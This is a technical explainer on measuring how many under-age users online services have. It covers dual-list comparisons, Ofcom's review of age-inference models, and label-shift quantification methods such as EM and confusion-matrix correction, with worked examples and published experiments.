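Suppose a model finds 4,000 under-age accounts, user reports lead to 1,000, and 400 accounts are on both lists. The model has found 40% of the reported accounts. If it has also found 40% of the under-age accounts that weren't reported, the service has 10,000 under-age accounts in total.

That "if" requires the two lists to be independent, and several features of moderation make them dependent:

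- A child who posts many videos is easier for both the model and other users to notice. The overlap is then too large and the estimate too low.
- If a service removes an account as soon as it appears on one list, the account can't appear on the other. The overlap is too small and the estimate too high.
- Adults flagged by mistake lengthen the lists but seldom appear on both. If a fifth of the accounts on each list belonged to adults and all 400 shared accounts to minors, the true total would be 6,400 rather than 10,000.

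The method would not have worked with TikTok's 2024 procedure. According to the eSafety Commissioner, when a user reported an account as under-age, TikTok's models assessed it first, and the company discarded the report if they gave it a low likelihood. Moderators therefore saw only reports of accounts that the models had also rated as likely to be under-age. Comparing those reports with the models' detections would suggest that the models missed almost nobody. To use the method, TikTok would need to keep the raw reports and have moderators review a sample of the discarded ones.

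As the regulator describes it, neither TikTok's nor Twitch's research compared two lists. A service with both a model and a reporting button could easily compare the accounts its model flags with those users report, but the result would be a rough check at best. Replacing the user reports with a random sample of reviewed accounts would remove the main source of dependence between the lists, because conspicuous children would be no more likely than others to be drawn. The service could then estimate the share of minors directly from the sample and use the overlap with the model's list to measure the model's recall.

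### Ofcom's outside check on age inference

Regulators can't sample accounts from a company's database without its help. So when Ofcom concluded in July 2026 that some age-inference models may have missed many children, it relied on the comparison in the previous section between the companies' counts of protected users and its own estimates.

Without the unpublished figures, outsiders can't tell whether the typical gap was 10% or 80%. Ofcom says it combined several sources to make its estimates and gave each company a chance to clarify its data. The annex describes Ofcom's research but doesn't explain which sources it used for these estimates or how it used them. Two of the sources described there measured actual use. One was a study that recorded the devices of 701 children aged 8 to 14 for 28 days, and the other was a commercial audience panel that included roughly 128 people aged 15 to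 17. If half of those older teenagers used a service, the margin of error would be about nine percentage points even for a simple random sample. Ofcom could use data of this kind to detect a model that misses half the teenagers on a service, but not one that misses a tenth.

Part of the gap may come from comparing people to accounts, and children who use a parent's account could widen it. The effect varies by service: in the Australian survey, 95% of 13- to 15-year-olds who used Snapchat had their own account, compared with 49% of those who used YouTube. On a service like YouTube, a company could classify every account holder correctly and still appear to miss about half of the children in this age group. Because the four services are unnamed, readers can't judge how much of Ofcom's result this explains.

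Another bias favours the companies. Ofcom expects services that rely on inference to protect everyone they have not yet determined to be an adult, including users the model cannot confidently classify. If the companies followed that rule, their counts included some adults, and a count below Ofcom's estimate would mean they missed more children than the difference between the two figures.

Ofcom's conclusion is therefore plausible, but its report doesn't show how many children any model missed. Its evidence on harmful content is less direct. In late 2025, 73% of 11- to 17-year-olds recalled seeing harmful content in the previous four weeks, compared with 70% before the new duties began. Poor age inference could be one reason the share didn't fall, but so could weak moderation or recommendation systems that promote harmful posts.

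Ofcom's *Age checks helping make online experiences safer for UK children* (2026) nevertheless announced a formal investigation into TikTok and told companies that rely on inference to switch to another method or prove that theirs is highly effective. The most direct evidence of effectiveness would be an audit of accounts the model had classified as adult. If the model classified 90% of all accounts as adult and 1% of those belonged to minors, it would have missed minors holding 0.9% of all accounts. Its sensitivity would be 92.5% if minors held 12% of all accounts, but 64% if they held only 2.5%.

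## Estimating the share from a model's own scores

An audit needs verified ages for at least a sample of the service's users, but under certain conditions a service can estimate the share of minors without them. It runs its age-inference model on every account, counts how many accounts receive each score, and calculates what share of minors would produce that distribution. The service still needs some people of known age, such as volunteers who helped to train and test the model, but they don't have to be its users. Machine learning researchers call this kind of estimation quantification.

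Take an invented model that developers trained on equal numbers of minors and adults, and that gives only three scores:

| Score | Frequency among minors | Frequency among adults | Accounts on a service with 10% minors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 63% | 7% | 12.6% |
| 0.5 | 30% | 30% | 30.0% |
| 0.1 | 7% | 63% | 57.4% |

The model is calibrated on its training mix, where, for example, 63 of every 70 people who score 0.9 are minors. The last column weights the other two by the service's shares of minors and adults, so the top row is (0.10 × 63%) + (0.90 × 7%) = 12.6%. An operator sees only the last column and has to estimate the 10% share of minors from it.

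Averaging the scores gives (0.126 × 0.9) + (0.300 × 0.5) + (0.574 × 0.1), or 32.1%, which is more than three times the true share because every score includes the training prior of 50%. The operator could remove that prior with the replacement formula from the first section, but the formula requires the new prior as an input, and that is the share the operator is trying to estimate.

### The label-shift assumption

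Write y for a person's age status (minor or adult) and x for the evidence about them. The label-shift assumption is that

P(x | y) on the service = P(x | y) in the training data, for every x and y

while the share of minors, P(y), may differ. Minors on the service must produce each kind of evidence as often as the training minors did, and the same goes for adults. Developers may choose how many minors to put in the training data, but they may not choose minors for how childlike they seem.

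A slightly weaker condition is enough. Ziegler and Czyż (2023), in *Bayesian Quantification with Black-Box Estimators*, point out that only the model's outputs need to keep the same frequencies within each group. If teenagers adopt new slang but the model's outputs don't depend on slang, the estimate is unaffected.

A rival assumption, covariate shift, holds P(y | x) fixed instead, so a person with given evidence is as likely to be a minor on the service as in the training data. The model's scores would then still be correct, and the true share would be 32.1%. The same three percentages therefore give a share of 10% or 32%, depending on the assumption, and the operator cannot tell from the scores which assumption to make. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) associates label shift with problems in which the label causes the evidence,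 as a disease causes symptoms. Age inference fits that description fairly well, since being 12 affects a child's face and spelling, and not the other way round.

The label-shift assumption can fail because "minor" and "adult" are broad categories. Suppose the service's minors are mostly 16 and 17, while the training minors were younger. Its minors might then score 0.9 only 42% of the time and 0.1 28% of the time. If 10% of users are minors, the service would see 10.5%, 30% and 59.5% of accounts at the three scores, exactly the shares expected under label shift if 6.25% were minors. The two main methods described below would both estimate 6.25%, and scoring more accounts would not correct the error.

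Changes in adults' scores usually distort the estimate more than changes in minors' scores, because there are more adults. On a service popular with students, 12% of adults might score 0.9 instead of 7%. An operator who didn't know this would attribute the extra high scores to minors and could estimate their share at 18% when it was actually 10%.

The operator can sometimes detect a violation of the assumption. In the example, 30% of minors and 30% of adults score 0.5, so 30% of all accounts must score 0.5 whatever the share of minors. If the operator finds 34% instead, something other than the share has changed. Finding 30% doesn't confirm the assumption, though, as the case of the older minors shows.

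### The EM procedure

Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker gave the best-known solution in 2002. In *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, they used expectation-maximization (EM), a general method for problems with missing data. Here the missing data are the users' ages. With s for an account's score, π₀ for the training prior and π for the current estimate of the share, the steps are:

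1. Set π equal to π₀.
2. Compute each account's posterior as if π were the true share: p = s(π/π₀) ÷ [s(π/π₀) + (1 − s)(1 − π)/(1 − π₀)].
3. Replace π with the average of these posteriors over all accounts.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until π stops changing.

In the example, the first round changes nothing in step 2, because the estimate still equals the training prior. Its average is therefore the plain average of the scores. Later rounds improve on it:

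| Round | Share assumed | Posterior at a score of 0.9 | Posterior at 0.5 | Posterior at 0.1 | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 90% | 50% | 10% | 32.1% |
| 2 | 32.1% | 81% | 32.1% | 5.0% | 22.7% |
| 3 | 22.7% | 73% | 22.7% | 3.2% | 17.8% |
| 4 | 17.8% | 66% | 17.8% | 2.3% | 15.0% |
| Final | 10% | 50% | 10% | 1.2% | 10% |

The estimate is 10.6% after ten rounds and within 0.1 percentage points of the true 10% after about 16. It stops changing at 10% because the posteriors then average 10%. The operator also gets corrected probabilities for individual accounts. For example, a user of this service who scores 0.9 has only a 50% chance of being a minor.

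The procedure works because each round raises the likelihood, which measures how well a given share explains the observed scores. Apart from a constant, its logarithm is

log L(π) = sum over accounts of log[πs/π₀ + (1 − π)(1 − s)/(1 − π₀)]

The expression in square brackets measures how common accounts with score s would be on a service whose share of minors was π. EM searches for the share that makes the whole set of scores most probable.

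Saerens and colleagues set π₀ to the proportion of each class in the training data. In *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (2020), Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar recommend using the model's average calibrated score on held-out labelled data instead. Suppose half the people in that data are minors but the scores average 0.53. If an operator enters 50%, EM will drift away from its starting point even on a service with exactly the same mix. Entering 53% prevents this.

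### One peak, but possibly in the wrong place

Alexandari and colleagues proved that EM can't stop at a local maximum, a share with a higher likelihood than nearby shares but not the highest overall. Saerens and colleagues had warned that it might. Each term in the sum is the logarithm of a straight-line function of π. Such a logarithm never curves upwards, so the sum doesn't either. The likelihood therefore has no lower peak where EM could stop, and the operator can start from any share strictly between 0% and 100%. The proof requires only that the training data contain some people from each group.

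A single peak doesn't guarantee a correct answer, because the formula treats the scores as correct probabilities. Suppose the invented model is overconfident and reports 0.99 and 0.01 where it should report 0.9 and 0.1. It still sorts people the same way, but EM now settles at 17.3%. If the model is underconfident and reports 0.8 and 0.2, EM falls to 0%. Scoring more accounts would not correct either estimate. Both faulty models' scores still average 0.5 on the training mix, so checking the average wouldn't reveal the fault.

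*A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (Garg, Wu and colleagues, 2020) shows that if the model is calibrated and its scores are distributed differently for minors and adults, the true share is the only maximum of the likelihood, and EM's estimate converges to it as the number of accounts grows. *Robust Label Shift Quantification* (2025) also proves that these conditions are sufficient for a consistent estimate. The model needs to be calibrated only on the training mix, since calibrating it to the service itself would require knowing the share of minors in advance.

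Developers can usually improve calibration with held-out labelled data. Like Godau and colleagues, Alexandari and colleagues got better results by rescaling the raw outputs and adding an offset for each class than by rescaling alone. For a model that only separates minors from adults, doing both amounts to Platt scaling, an older method that fits a slope and an intercept to the raw score.

*Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (Zhang, Batista and Kanhere, 2026) describes a newer method that depends less on calibration. It starts with the accounts about which the model is most confident, takes the model's preferred label for each as correct, and computes a provisional share from those labels. It then works through the remaining accounts in order of decreasing confidence, correcting each score with the current share, assigning a label and updating the share. Finally, it relabels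 every account using the final share. The share is computed from the labels alone, so the probabilities don't have to be exactly right.

However, the method assumes that the model is accurate and confident about most people. With the weak model in the example, the estimate would be 12.6%, because the method would label everyone who scored 0.9 a minor, including the half who are adults. If the true share were 5%, the last pass would label everybody an adult and the estimate would be zero. Models that infer age from behaviour may well be more like this weak model than the one the method assumes.

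### The confusion-matrix method and its general form

An operator who distrusts the scores can reduce them to flags. Suppose the service flags every account that scores 0.9. On people of known age, this catches 63% of minors and 7% of adults. The flagged share on the service must then be

0.126 = 0.63π + 0.07(1 − π)

so π = (0.126 − 0.07) ÷ (0.63 − 0.07) = 10%. This is the Rogan-Gladen correction from the previous section with a model in place of human reviewers. It gives 10% for the overconfident and underconfident models too, because it uses measured error rates and ignores the size of the scores.

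Lipton and colleagues call the general form black-box shift estimation. It works for any number of classes and any model, including one the operator can't inspect. The operator first builds a confusion matrix C, whose entry in row i and column j is the proportion of people truly in class j whom the model puts in class i. If q is the list of true shares on the service and d the list of shares that the model assigns to each class, then

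d = Cq, so q = C⁻¹d

C comes from labelled data and d from unlabelled accounts. With minors listed first, the example has

- C = [0.63, 0.07; 0.37, 0.93]
- d = [0.126; 0.874]
- q = [0.10; 0.90]

Lipton and colleagues solve for weights, each of which is a class's share on the service divided by its share in the training data. Here the weights are 0.2 for minors (10% ÷ 50%) and 1.8 for adults (90% ÷ 50%). Developers can retrain the model with these weights to suit the service's mix of minors and adults. After submitting their paper, Lipton and colleagues learned that epidemiologists had published a similar estimator in 1966.

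The operator can also use average scores instead of flags, which gives a "soft" confusion matrix. In the example, the average score is 0.724 for minors, 0.276 for adults and 0.3208 for all users, so the share is (0.3208 − 0.276) ÷ (0.724 − 0.276) = 10%. Flagging everyone who scores at least 0.5 also gives 10%. Comparing several such estimates is an easy check on label shift. If they disagree by more than chance allows, something about minors or adults has changed, or the labelled data were unrepresentative. On the student service, for example, the two cut-offs could give 18% and 24%.

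Garg and colleagues show that EM and the confusion-matrix method are closely related. Both find the mixture of groups that best reproduces the model's output, but the confusion-matrix method first discards the differences between scores on the same side of the cut-off. This loses information, but only a little in the example.

An operator can also use either method to test whether the share has changed since training. Lipton and colleagues prove that, under label shift and with an invertible matrix, the share is unchanged exactly when the distribution of the model's outputs is unchanged, so an operator can compare the two sets of outputs with a standard statistical test. Saerens and colleagues double the difference between the log-likelihoods at the estimated share and at the training share, then compare the result with a chi-squared distribution. With only 100 accounts from the example service,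 the typical result would be about 31, far above the usual threshold of 3.84.

It is more realistic to use the tests to compare this month's accounts with last month's. Even then, a significant result could mean that minors' behavior had changed rather than their share, because both tests assume label shift.

### When the scores can't settle the share

The share of minors is identifiable only if no other share would produce the same distribution of scores. With two groups, it is enough that minors and adults have different score distributions. If both groups receive each score at the same rate, every share predicts the same overall distribution, so the likelihood is flat and the confusion-matrix formula divides by zero.

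With three or more groups, pairwise differences are not enough. Garg and colleagues require linear independence, which rules out reproducing one group's scores by combining those of the others. Here is an invented model that sorts users into three classes:

| Model's output | True under-13s | True 13- to 17-year-olds | True adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 13 | 70% | 40% | 10% |
| 13 to 17 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
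| Adult | 10% | 40% | 70% |

The three groups' columns differ, but the teenagers' column is exactly halfway between the other two. Suppose one service has 10% under-13s, no teenagers and 90% adults, while another has no under-13s, 20% teenagers and 80% adults. On both services, the model would classify 16% of users as under 13, 20% as teenagers and 64% as adults. No method could distinguish the services using these outputs, even though the share of minors is twice as high on the second.

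Real data rarely produce such an exact match. A near match is more likely, and it makes the estimate extremely sensitive to small errors. Lipton and colleagues show that, up to a constant, the squared error in the weights is at most about

(1/σ²) × [‖w‖² log(n)/n + k log(m)/m]

where n is the number of labelled people, m the number of scored accounts, k the number of classes and ‖w‖² the sum of the squared weights. The smallest eigenvalue of the confusion matrix, σ, falls to zero when the model can't distinguish the classes. In the two-class example it is 0.28, half the gap between the 63% of minors and the 7% of adults who are flagged. A model with half that gap would need roughly four times as much data for the same precision.

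The methods also fail for groups missing from the training data, regardless of sample size. A model trained on 13- to 17-year-olds and adults has no category for 9-year-olds, so the methods will count any 9-year-olds on the service as some mixture of the other groups.

Pham, Herrmann and Zabih (2025), in *Improving realistic semi-supervised learning with doubly robust estimation*, describe label shift as an assumption about missing data: whether a person's label is missing may depend on the label, but on nothing else about them. They note that this assumption is enough to identify the true distribution of labels, and so the share of minors. That is no longer guaranteed if volunteers with known ages differ from the service's users in other ways that affect the scores.

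### Pulling the estimate towards an outside figure

A small service may have too few accounts for a stable estimate, and the confusion-matrix method can even give an impossible one. Sipka and colleagues describe a model that is right 80% of the time for each of two classes but assigns every user in a sample to the first class. Inverting the matrix then gives shares of 133% and −33%. They instead search only among possible shares for the one that makes the model's decisions most likely. With two classes, this moves a negative estimate to zero, but with more classes the result can differ from setting each negative share to zero separately.

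Regularization tackles the instability by pulling uncertain estimates towards a default. Azizzadenesheli, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Regularized Learning for Domain Adaptation under Label Shifts*, add a penalty for moving away from weights of 1, and then shrink the result again:

final weight = 1 + λ × (estimated weight − 1)

λ runs from 0 to 1 and should be smaller when data are scarce. A weight of 1 means that the group is as common on the service as in the training data. In the example, λ = 0.5 would turn the weights of 0.2 and 1.8 into 0.6 and 1.4, and the estimated share of minors would rise from 10% to 30%.

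That default makes little sense for age inference, where developers often train on equal numbers of minors and adults for convenience. An operator with a survey figure could weight the labelled data to match it before applying the method. If the surveyed share were 8%, a weight of 1 would then correspond to a share of 8%, and λ = 0.5 would give an estimate of 9%.

Bayesian methods handle an outside figure more naturally. The operator describes what the survey suggests as a probability distribution over possible shares, then updates it with the scores. (This is a prior for the share itself, which is in turn the prior for each user.) Ziegler and Czyż use a Dirichlet distribution, which reduces to a beta distribution for two groups. Their model also treats the confusion matrix as uncertain, with three sets of counts as its data:

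- the number of labelled people in each class
- how the model classified the labelled people in each class
- how many of the service's accounts the model put in each class

A computer then draws thousands of combinations of shares and error rates that are consistent with these counts. None of the shares can be negative.

Suppose a survey suggests that 8% of users are minors, and the operator gives it as much weight as a random sample of 200 users of known age. The model scores 500 accounts on the service and flags 63 as minors, or 12.6%. If the model's error rates are known exactly, the flags alone would give an estimate of 10%, with a margin of error of about five points. Combining them with the survey gives about 8.7%, with a margin of about three points. With 50,000 accounts and the same flagged share, the combined estimate would be almost exactly 10%, because the survey would carry very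 little weight.

The operator has to judge how much weight to give the survey. A survey of 1,000 children may deserve less weight than 200 verified users if the account holders in the survey differ from the users the model scores. One option that Sipka and colleagues test is a symmetric Dirichlet distribution that favours even splits. The operator should avoid it because it pulls the estimated share of minors towards 50%.

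An outside figure can hide a failure of the model. Ziegler and Czyż note that if the model's output contains no information about the classes, the final distribution is the same as the initial one, however many accounts the operator scores. A manager who saw only "8%, plus or minus four points" might not realise that the scores had added nothing to the survey. Reporting the estimate with and without the survey avoids this. It also shows when the survey and the scores conflict, in which case finding out which is wrong is probably better than averaging them.

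### Attaching an interval

Both the sample of accounts that the operator scores and the sample of labelled people used to measure the model's errors add uncertainty to the estimate. If the error rates were known exactly, scoring 10,000 accounts in the 10% example would give a margin of about 1.2 points for the confusion-matrix method and 1.1 for EM. Verifying the age of all 10,000 users would reduce the margin to 0.6 points.

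The size of the labelled sample often limits precision more than the number of accounts scored. If the error rates came from 500 minors and 500 adults, the margin for the confusion-matrix method would rise from 1.2 to about 3.9 points. Scoring a million accounts instead of 10,000 would only bring it down to 3.7. Recruiting another thousand adults of known age would reduce it to about 2.5, because the false-alarm rate is the main source of uncertainty, as it was with human reviewers.

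A bootstrap can account for sampling error in both the labelled data and the scored accounts. The operator resamples the labelled minors, the labelled adults and the scored accounts separately, with replacement, then recalculates the error rates (or the calibration, for EM) and estimates the share again. After about a thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the estimates form the interval.

Tasche (2019), in *Confidence intervals for class prevalences under prior probability shift*, used simulated data to compare ways of constructing these intervals. Some standard formulas left out the uncertainty from the training sample, but the bootstrap can include it. Maximum likelihood with a bootstrap and the soft version of the confusion-matrix method gave consistently short intervals, while the plain version gave the longest. More accurate models also produced shorter intervals. A poor classifier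 can still be good enough for estimating a share, but the operator has to accept a wider interval or use a larger sample.

Intervals of this kind don't account for the error that arises when the label shift assumption fails. In the earlier example with older minors, a service with enough data could report 6.25% with a margin of error of 0.1 points and still be wrong by nearly four points.

### Several age bands

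Splitting the population into narrower age bands makes the label shift assumption more plausible, since 18- to 24-year-olds on two services probably resemble each other more than all adults do. The EM procedure stays almost the same, except that the model has to give each account a score for every band. In each round, the operator multiplies an account's original score for each band by the band's current estimated share divided by its share in the training data. The operator then rescales each account's results to add up to 1 and averages them over all accounts to get the new shares. The estimated share of minors is the sum of the final shares for the bands under the age limit.

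The student service shows what this can achieve. Suppose the invented model's original three scores have these frequencies among the two groups of adults:

| Score | Minors | Adults aged 18 to 24 | Adults aged 25 and over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 63% | 22% | 2% |
| 0.5 | 30% | 42% | 26% |
| 0.1 | 7% | 36% | 72% |

A quarter of the adults in the training data were under 25, which gives the overall adult score frequencies of 7%, 30% and 63% used so far. On the student service, half of the adults are under 25 and 10% of all users are minors. The model gives a score of 0.9 to 17.1% of accounts, 0.5 to 33.6% and 0.1 to 49.3%. If users are divided only into minors and adults, the confusion-matrix method with a cut-off of 0.9 puts the share of minors at 18%, and EM puts it at about 20%. Solving for three groups recovers the correct shares of 10% minors, 45% younger adults and 45% older adults.

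With 10,000 accounts and exact error rates, the correction widens the margin of error on the share of minors from 1.3 to 2.8 points. It is still the better choice for a service this far from the training mix, because the two-group estimate was wrong by at least eight points. Two groups would do better if the service's adults closely matched the training adults.

In *Beyond Invariance*, Sun, Ebrahimi and colleagues (2022) developed a version of EM that could be used in this way. They combine the label with another characteristic that affects the evidence, and estimate the share of every combination. For age inference, the other characteristic might be language or type of device, and the combinations would include minors on phones and adults on computers. Label shift then has to hold only within each combination. The developers need training data that record the extra characteristic, but the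 service doesn't have to know it for its own users.

Many training sets record only whether a person is a minor, not their age. *Class and subclass probability re-estimation to adapt a classifier* describes a method for such cases. The method assumes that each class consists of unknown subclasses and that only the shares of these subclasses change. It could in principle adjust for a service whose minors are older than those in the training set. But the subclasses an algorithm finds may reflect something irrelevant, such as the language people write in, rather than age.

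### Age in years

Many face models estimate an age instead of giving a score for each band. An operator can treat every year of age as its own class and use the same EM update:

new share at age a = old share at age a × average over accounts of [P(estimate | a) ÷ P(estimate)]

Here P(estimate) is the sum, over all ages, of the current share at each age times P(estimate | that age). Astronomers sharpen blurred images with essentially the same calculation. In this case the model's errors blur the true age distribution.

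The share of minors is hard to estimate from a model's scores when neighbouring ages look alike. Suppose a model's errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of four years, and that everyone on one service is exactly 18, while half the users on another are 17 and half are 19. The estimates average 18 on both services, with a standard deviation of 4.0 years on the first and 4.1 on the second. To tell which service has no minors and which has 50%, the operator would have to know the size of the model's errors to within about 3%. A face model's errors could easily change by more than that when users switch to better cameras.

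Running EM for longer can make the estimate worse, because the best-fitting distribution is often a few sharp spikes, such as many 16-year-olds and 21-year-olds with nobody in between. To avoid this, the operator can require the shares to change smoothly from one age to the next, or start from a survey's age curve and let the data adjust it slightly. Both methods add outside information. For an age limit of 18, that information may largely determine how the estimate divides 17-year-olds from 18-year-olds, since the model's own estimates barely distinguish them. Age bands that don't end at the limit, such as under 16, 16 to 20, and 21 and over, would give more reliable shares, but the operator would still need a survey or an audit to split the middle band at 18.

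## Experiments that test the score-based methods

Researchers usually test these methods on data where they have set the share themselves, so that they know the right answer. They train a classifier on labelled data with one mix of classes and draw a test set with a different mix from held-back data. They then run the method without the test labels and compare its estimate with the mix they chose.

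Researchers commonly choose the new mix in one of two ways. In a "tweak-one" shift, they fix the share of one class, say at 1% or 90%, and divide the rest equally among the other classes. In a Dirichlet shift, they draw all the shares at random, and a number called α controls how uneven they are. Zhang and colleagues, who developed the incremental method described above, give examples for ten classes. The shares run from about 6% to 13% with α = 10, but with α = 0.1, one class has 44% and six have less than 1% each.

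The training and test examples come from the same pool, so label shift holds by design. The results therefore show how accurate the methods are when that assumption is true, but not how often it is true in practice.

### EM against the confusion-matrix methods

Alexandari and colleagues compared EM with the confusion-matrix methods on four image collections. One was CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten equally common classes, such as aeroplanes and cats. They trained ten networks and ran ten trials on each, measuring the squared error in the weights (a class's share in the test set divided by its share in training). Each class made up 10% of the training images, so a tenth of the typical weight error is roughly the error in a class's share. With α = 0.1 and 8,000 images in both the labelled sample and the test set, the typical errors in percentage points were:

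| Calibration | EM | Soft confusion matrix | Soft confusion matrix, regularized |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.89 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Temperature scaling (one constant for all raw outputs) | 0.83 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Bias-corrected (one constant, plus an offset for each class) | 0.15 | 0.32 | 0.30 |

EM went from worst to best once the calibration included offsets. The confusion-matrix methods, which don't need calibrated scores, barely changed.

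EM's advantage was smaller in other tests. With α = 10, it performed almost the same as the other methods on CIFAR-10, and on a collection with 100 classes the regularized method was slightly better than EM when the sample was large.

The experiment most like age inference used photographs of the retina, graded from 0 (healthy) to 4 (severe diabetic eye disease). The grades are ordered, as age bands are, and one is much more common than the rest, but none of the methods used the order. Healthy eyes were 73% of the original data, and the researchers raised this to 90% in one set of tests. With 1,500 labelled images, EM with bias-corrected calibration had a typical weight error of about 0.10, compared with 0.15 for the regularized method. The correct weight for each diseased grade was 0.37, so an error of 0.10 would make the estimate of a grade's share wrong by more than a quarter of its true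 value.

### Why temperature scaling is not enough

With two classes, temperature scaling moves all the scores towards 0.5 or away from it, but can't move a score from one side to the other. So it can correct a model that is too confident, but not one that systematically overestimates the probability that users are minors.

Suppose a fault multiplies the odds of every score from the previous section's invented model by 1.5, so that scores of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 become 0.93, 0.60 and 0.14. The average score on the half-and-half training mix then rises from 0.5 to 0.556. Rescaling with the best-fitting temperature changes the scores to 0.92, 0.60 and 0.15, which still average 0.555.

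EM turns this small bias into a large one. On a service with 10% minors, it would estimate 20%. Even on a service with the same mix as the training data, it would estimate 63% instead of 50%. In each round, the excess of high scores raises the estimated share of minors, which then raises every posterior in the next round. Adding an offset to the calibration removes the error, and EM estimates 10% on the first service.

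If the operator can't add an offset, using the average score of 0.555 as the training prior reduces the estimate from 20% to 13.5%. Alexandari and colleagues compared average scores with counted class shares as the training prior for the retinal images. After temperature scaling, EM with the counted shares cut accuracy by about 65 percentage points when half the eyes were healthy and by 92 when nine-tenths were. EM with the average scores raised accuracy by about two points in both cases. After bias-corrected calibration, the two choices gave the same results.

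They suspect that EM is so sensitive because it divides by the training prior, so a small absolute error matters most for a class that was rare in training. Developers who train on 2% minors should therefore worry about this more than those who train on 50%. Developers in either group can check for the bias by comparing the average calibrated score with the true share of minors in held-out labelled data.

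### Models trained on uneven classes

To test the methods, Sipka and colleagues trained networks on uneven data and evaluated them on even data, then did the reverse. They measured the accuracy of the corrected predictions, which tests the estimated shares only indirectly.

| Correction | ImageNet: uneven training, even test | CIFAR-100: even training, uneven test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.3% | 63.8% |
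| Inverted confusion matrix | 19.0% | 68.1% |
| Soft confusion matrix, possible shares only | 35.9% | 68.2% |
| EM, no calibration | 34.6% | 67.2% |
| EM, bias-corrected calibration | 27.3% | 69.2% |
| True shares, no calibration | 37.3% | 69.1% |

On ImageNet, inverting the confusion matrix gave much worse results than making no correction, and restricting the search to possible shares fixed the problem. Bias-corrected calibration improved EM when the training classes were balanced but made it much worse when they were not. Sipka and colleagues suggest that the class offsets may fit noise in the validation data. A model that separates only minors from adults has a single offset to fit, so this risk is probably smaller, but it could still matter if the labelled sample contains only a few dozen minors.

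Their results also show that a poorly chosen default can reduce accuracy. On a collection of photographs of places, EM raised accuracy from 58.2% to 82.6% when the test set was uneven. Adding a symmetric Dirichlet distribution, which favours even shares, lowered accuracy to 77.0%.

An operator with a good figure for the share probably doesn't need to retrain the model. When the researchers supplied the true shares, correcting the old scores beat retraining with matched sampling on all three collections, although they retrained only once for each. EM did slightly better than the researchers' own method when the test set was small, but they advise against estimating the shares at all from a very small one.

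### The incremental method

Zhang and colleagues tested their method on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with 50 random mixes for each value of α. On CIFAR-10, with α = 0.1 and 4,000 labelled images, counting the network's answers gave a typical error of about 2.2 points in a class's share. Without calibration, the regularized confusion-matrix method reduced this error to 0.5 points, while EM and the incremental method both had errors of around 1.0. With bias-corrected calibration, all three were close to 0.5.

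The incremental method had the lowest error in every setting that used calibration with class offsets, though its lead was often small. The claim that it beats EM under different calibrations is too strong, because it did slightly worse than EM in all nine settings on MNIST with temperature scaling.

When the researchers used the estimated shares to correct individual predictions under the most extreme shift, accuracy rose slightly, but average recall across the classes fell by "a significant margin". The corrected model found fewer members of the rare classes. On a service with few minors, an operator would likewise find fewer of them if it flagged only users whose corrected probability of being a minor exceeded 50%. With a 2.5% share of minors, the invented model would flag nobody at that cut-off, which is another reason to base the cut-off on how much harm each type of error does.

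### Competitions and two-class tests

LeQua is a public competition for methods that estimate class shares. Its 2022 edition used product reviews, some as text and some already converted to numbers, and had tasks with two classes and with many. According to *Quantification using Permutation-Invariant Networks based on Histograms* (2024), the target measure was relative absolute error, which divides each error by the true share. An error of half a percentage point therefore counts for much more when the true share is 2.5% than when it is 40%. *Continuous Sweep for Binary Quantification Learning* (2023) reports that EM and DyS both did very well. DyS finds the mixture of the two classes' score distributions that best matches the observed one.

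LeQua 2024 added a task with ordered classes and another with covariate shift. The ordered task is closer to estimating age bands, where confusing neighbouring bands is less serious than confusing distant ones. A method that performs best under label shift may do badly on the covariate-shift task, where a different part of the data distribution is assumed to change.

Gomes, Zalewski and Maletzke report a broader comparison in *Proceedings of the 4th International Workshop on Learning to Quantify* (Bunse, González and colleagues, 2024). They used 100 two-class datasets from different fields and drew samples of 100 cases in which one class's share ranged from 0% to 100%. They did not include EM. Of the 11 established methods, DyS had the best average rank, counting flags had the second worst, and averaging the raw scores had the worst. The soft confusion-matrix method ranked below the plain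 version, the opposite of the result on CIFAR-10. The models were simple logistic regressions, whose scores may have been less informative than a neural network's.

In the same volume edited by Bunse and colleagues, Tasche discusses a method by Jerome Friedman that often seems to beat EM on real-world data. The method flags everyone whose score exceeds the share of minors in the training data, then applies the confusion-matrix correction. This cut-off produces the largest possible gap between the flag rates of minors and adults. The evidence therefore doesn't point to one best method, and an operator would be wise to run at least two.

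### Shares below 5%

Many services have a share of minors below 5%, but few of these experiments provide much evidence about that range. In the comparison by Gomes and colleagues, the shares rose in steps of five points, so only one of the 21 settings, 0%, was below 5%, and a method could rank highly even if it were useless at 2%.

Alexandari and colleagues set one CIFAR-10 class to 1%. With 8,000 images, EM with bias-corrected calibration had a typical error of about 0.19 percentage points, averaged over all ten classes. If the rare class had the same error, its estimate would be off by about a fifth. Its error may well have been smaller than that of the other classes, but we can't tell from the published average.

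Simple counting is especially misleading when minors are a small share of users. *Ensemble Learning to Quantify*, a report by one of the LeQua 2024 teams, notes that the method's error grows linearly as the classes become more uneven. On a service with 2.5% minors, the invented model would flag 8.4% of users, more than three times the true share.

The confusion-matrix correction removes that bias, but the result is imprecise. If 2.5% of users are minors, the operator scores 10,000 accounts, and the model's error rates are known exactly, the margin of error is about one percentage point. If the false-alarm rate is instead estimated from 500 adults of known age, the margin is four points, and the estimate could easily be zero. To reduce the margin to half a point, the operator would have to score 100,000 accounts and test the model on about 50,000 adults of known age. An audit of 3,700 accounts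 gives the same precision. A more accurate model would need far fewer adults for testing, and the same adults could be used to test it for many services, if each service's adults resemble them.

### When minors or adults have changed

Sun and colleagues tested what happens when this last condition fails, using coloured digits and chest X-rays in which a second characteristic was linked to the label. They changed the strength of that link in the test data, so ordinary label shift no longer held. An uncorrected model got steadily worse as the link moved away from its training value, while models built to ignore the second characteristic were stable. The version of EM that estimates the share of every combination of label and characteristic did better than both, and its advantage grew when the link was strong in either direction. These results measure how well the models separated the classes,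 not how accurately EM estimated the shares. The researchers also knew which characteristic would change, whereas an operator moving an age model to a new service may not.

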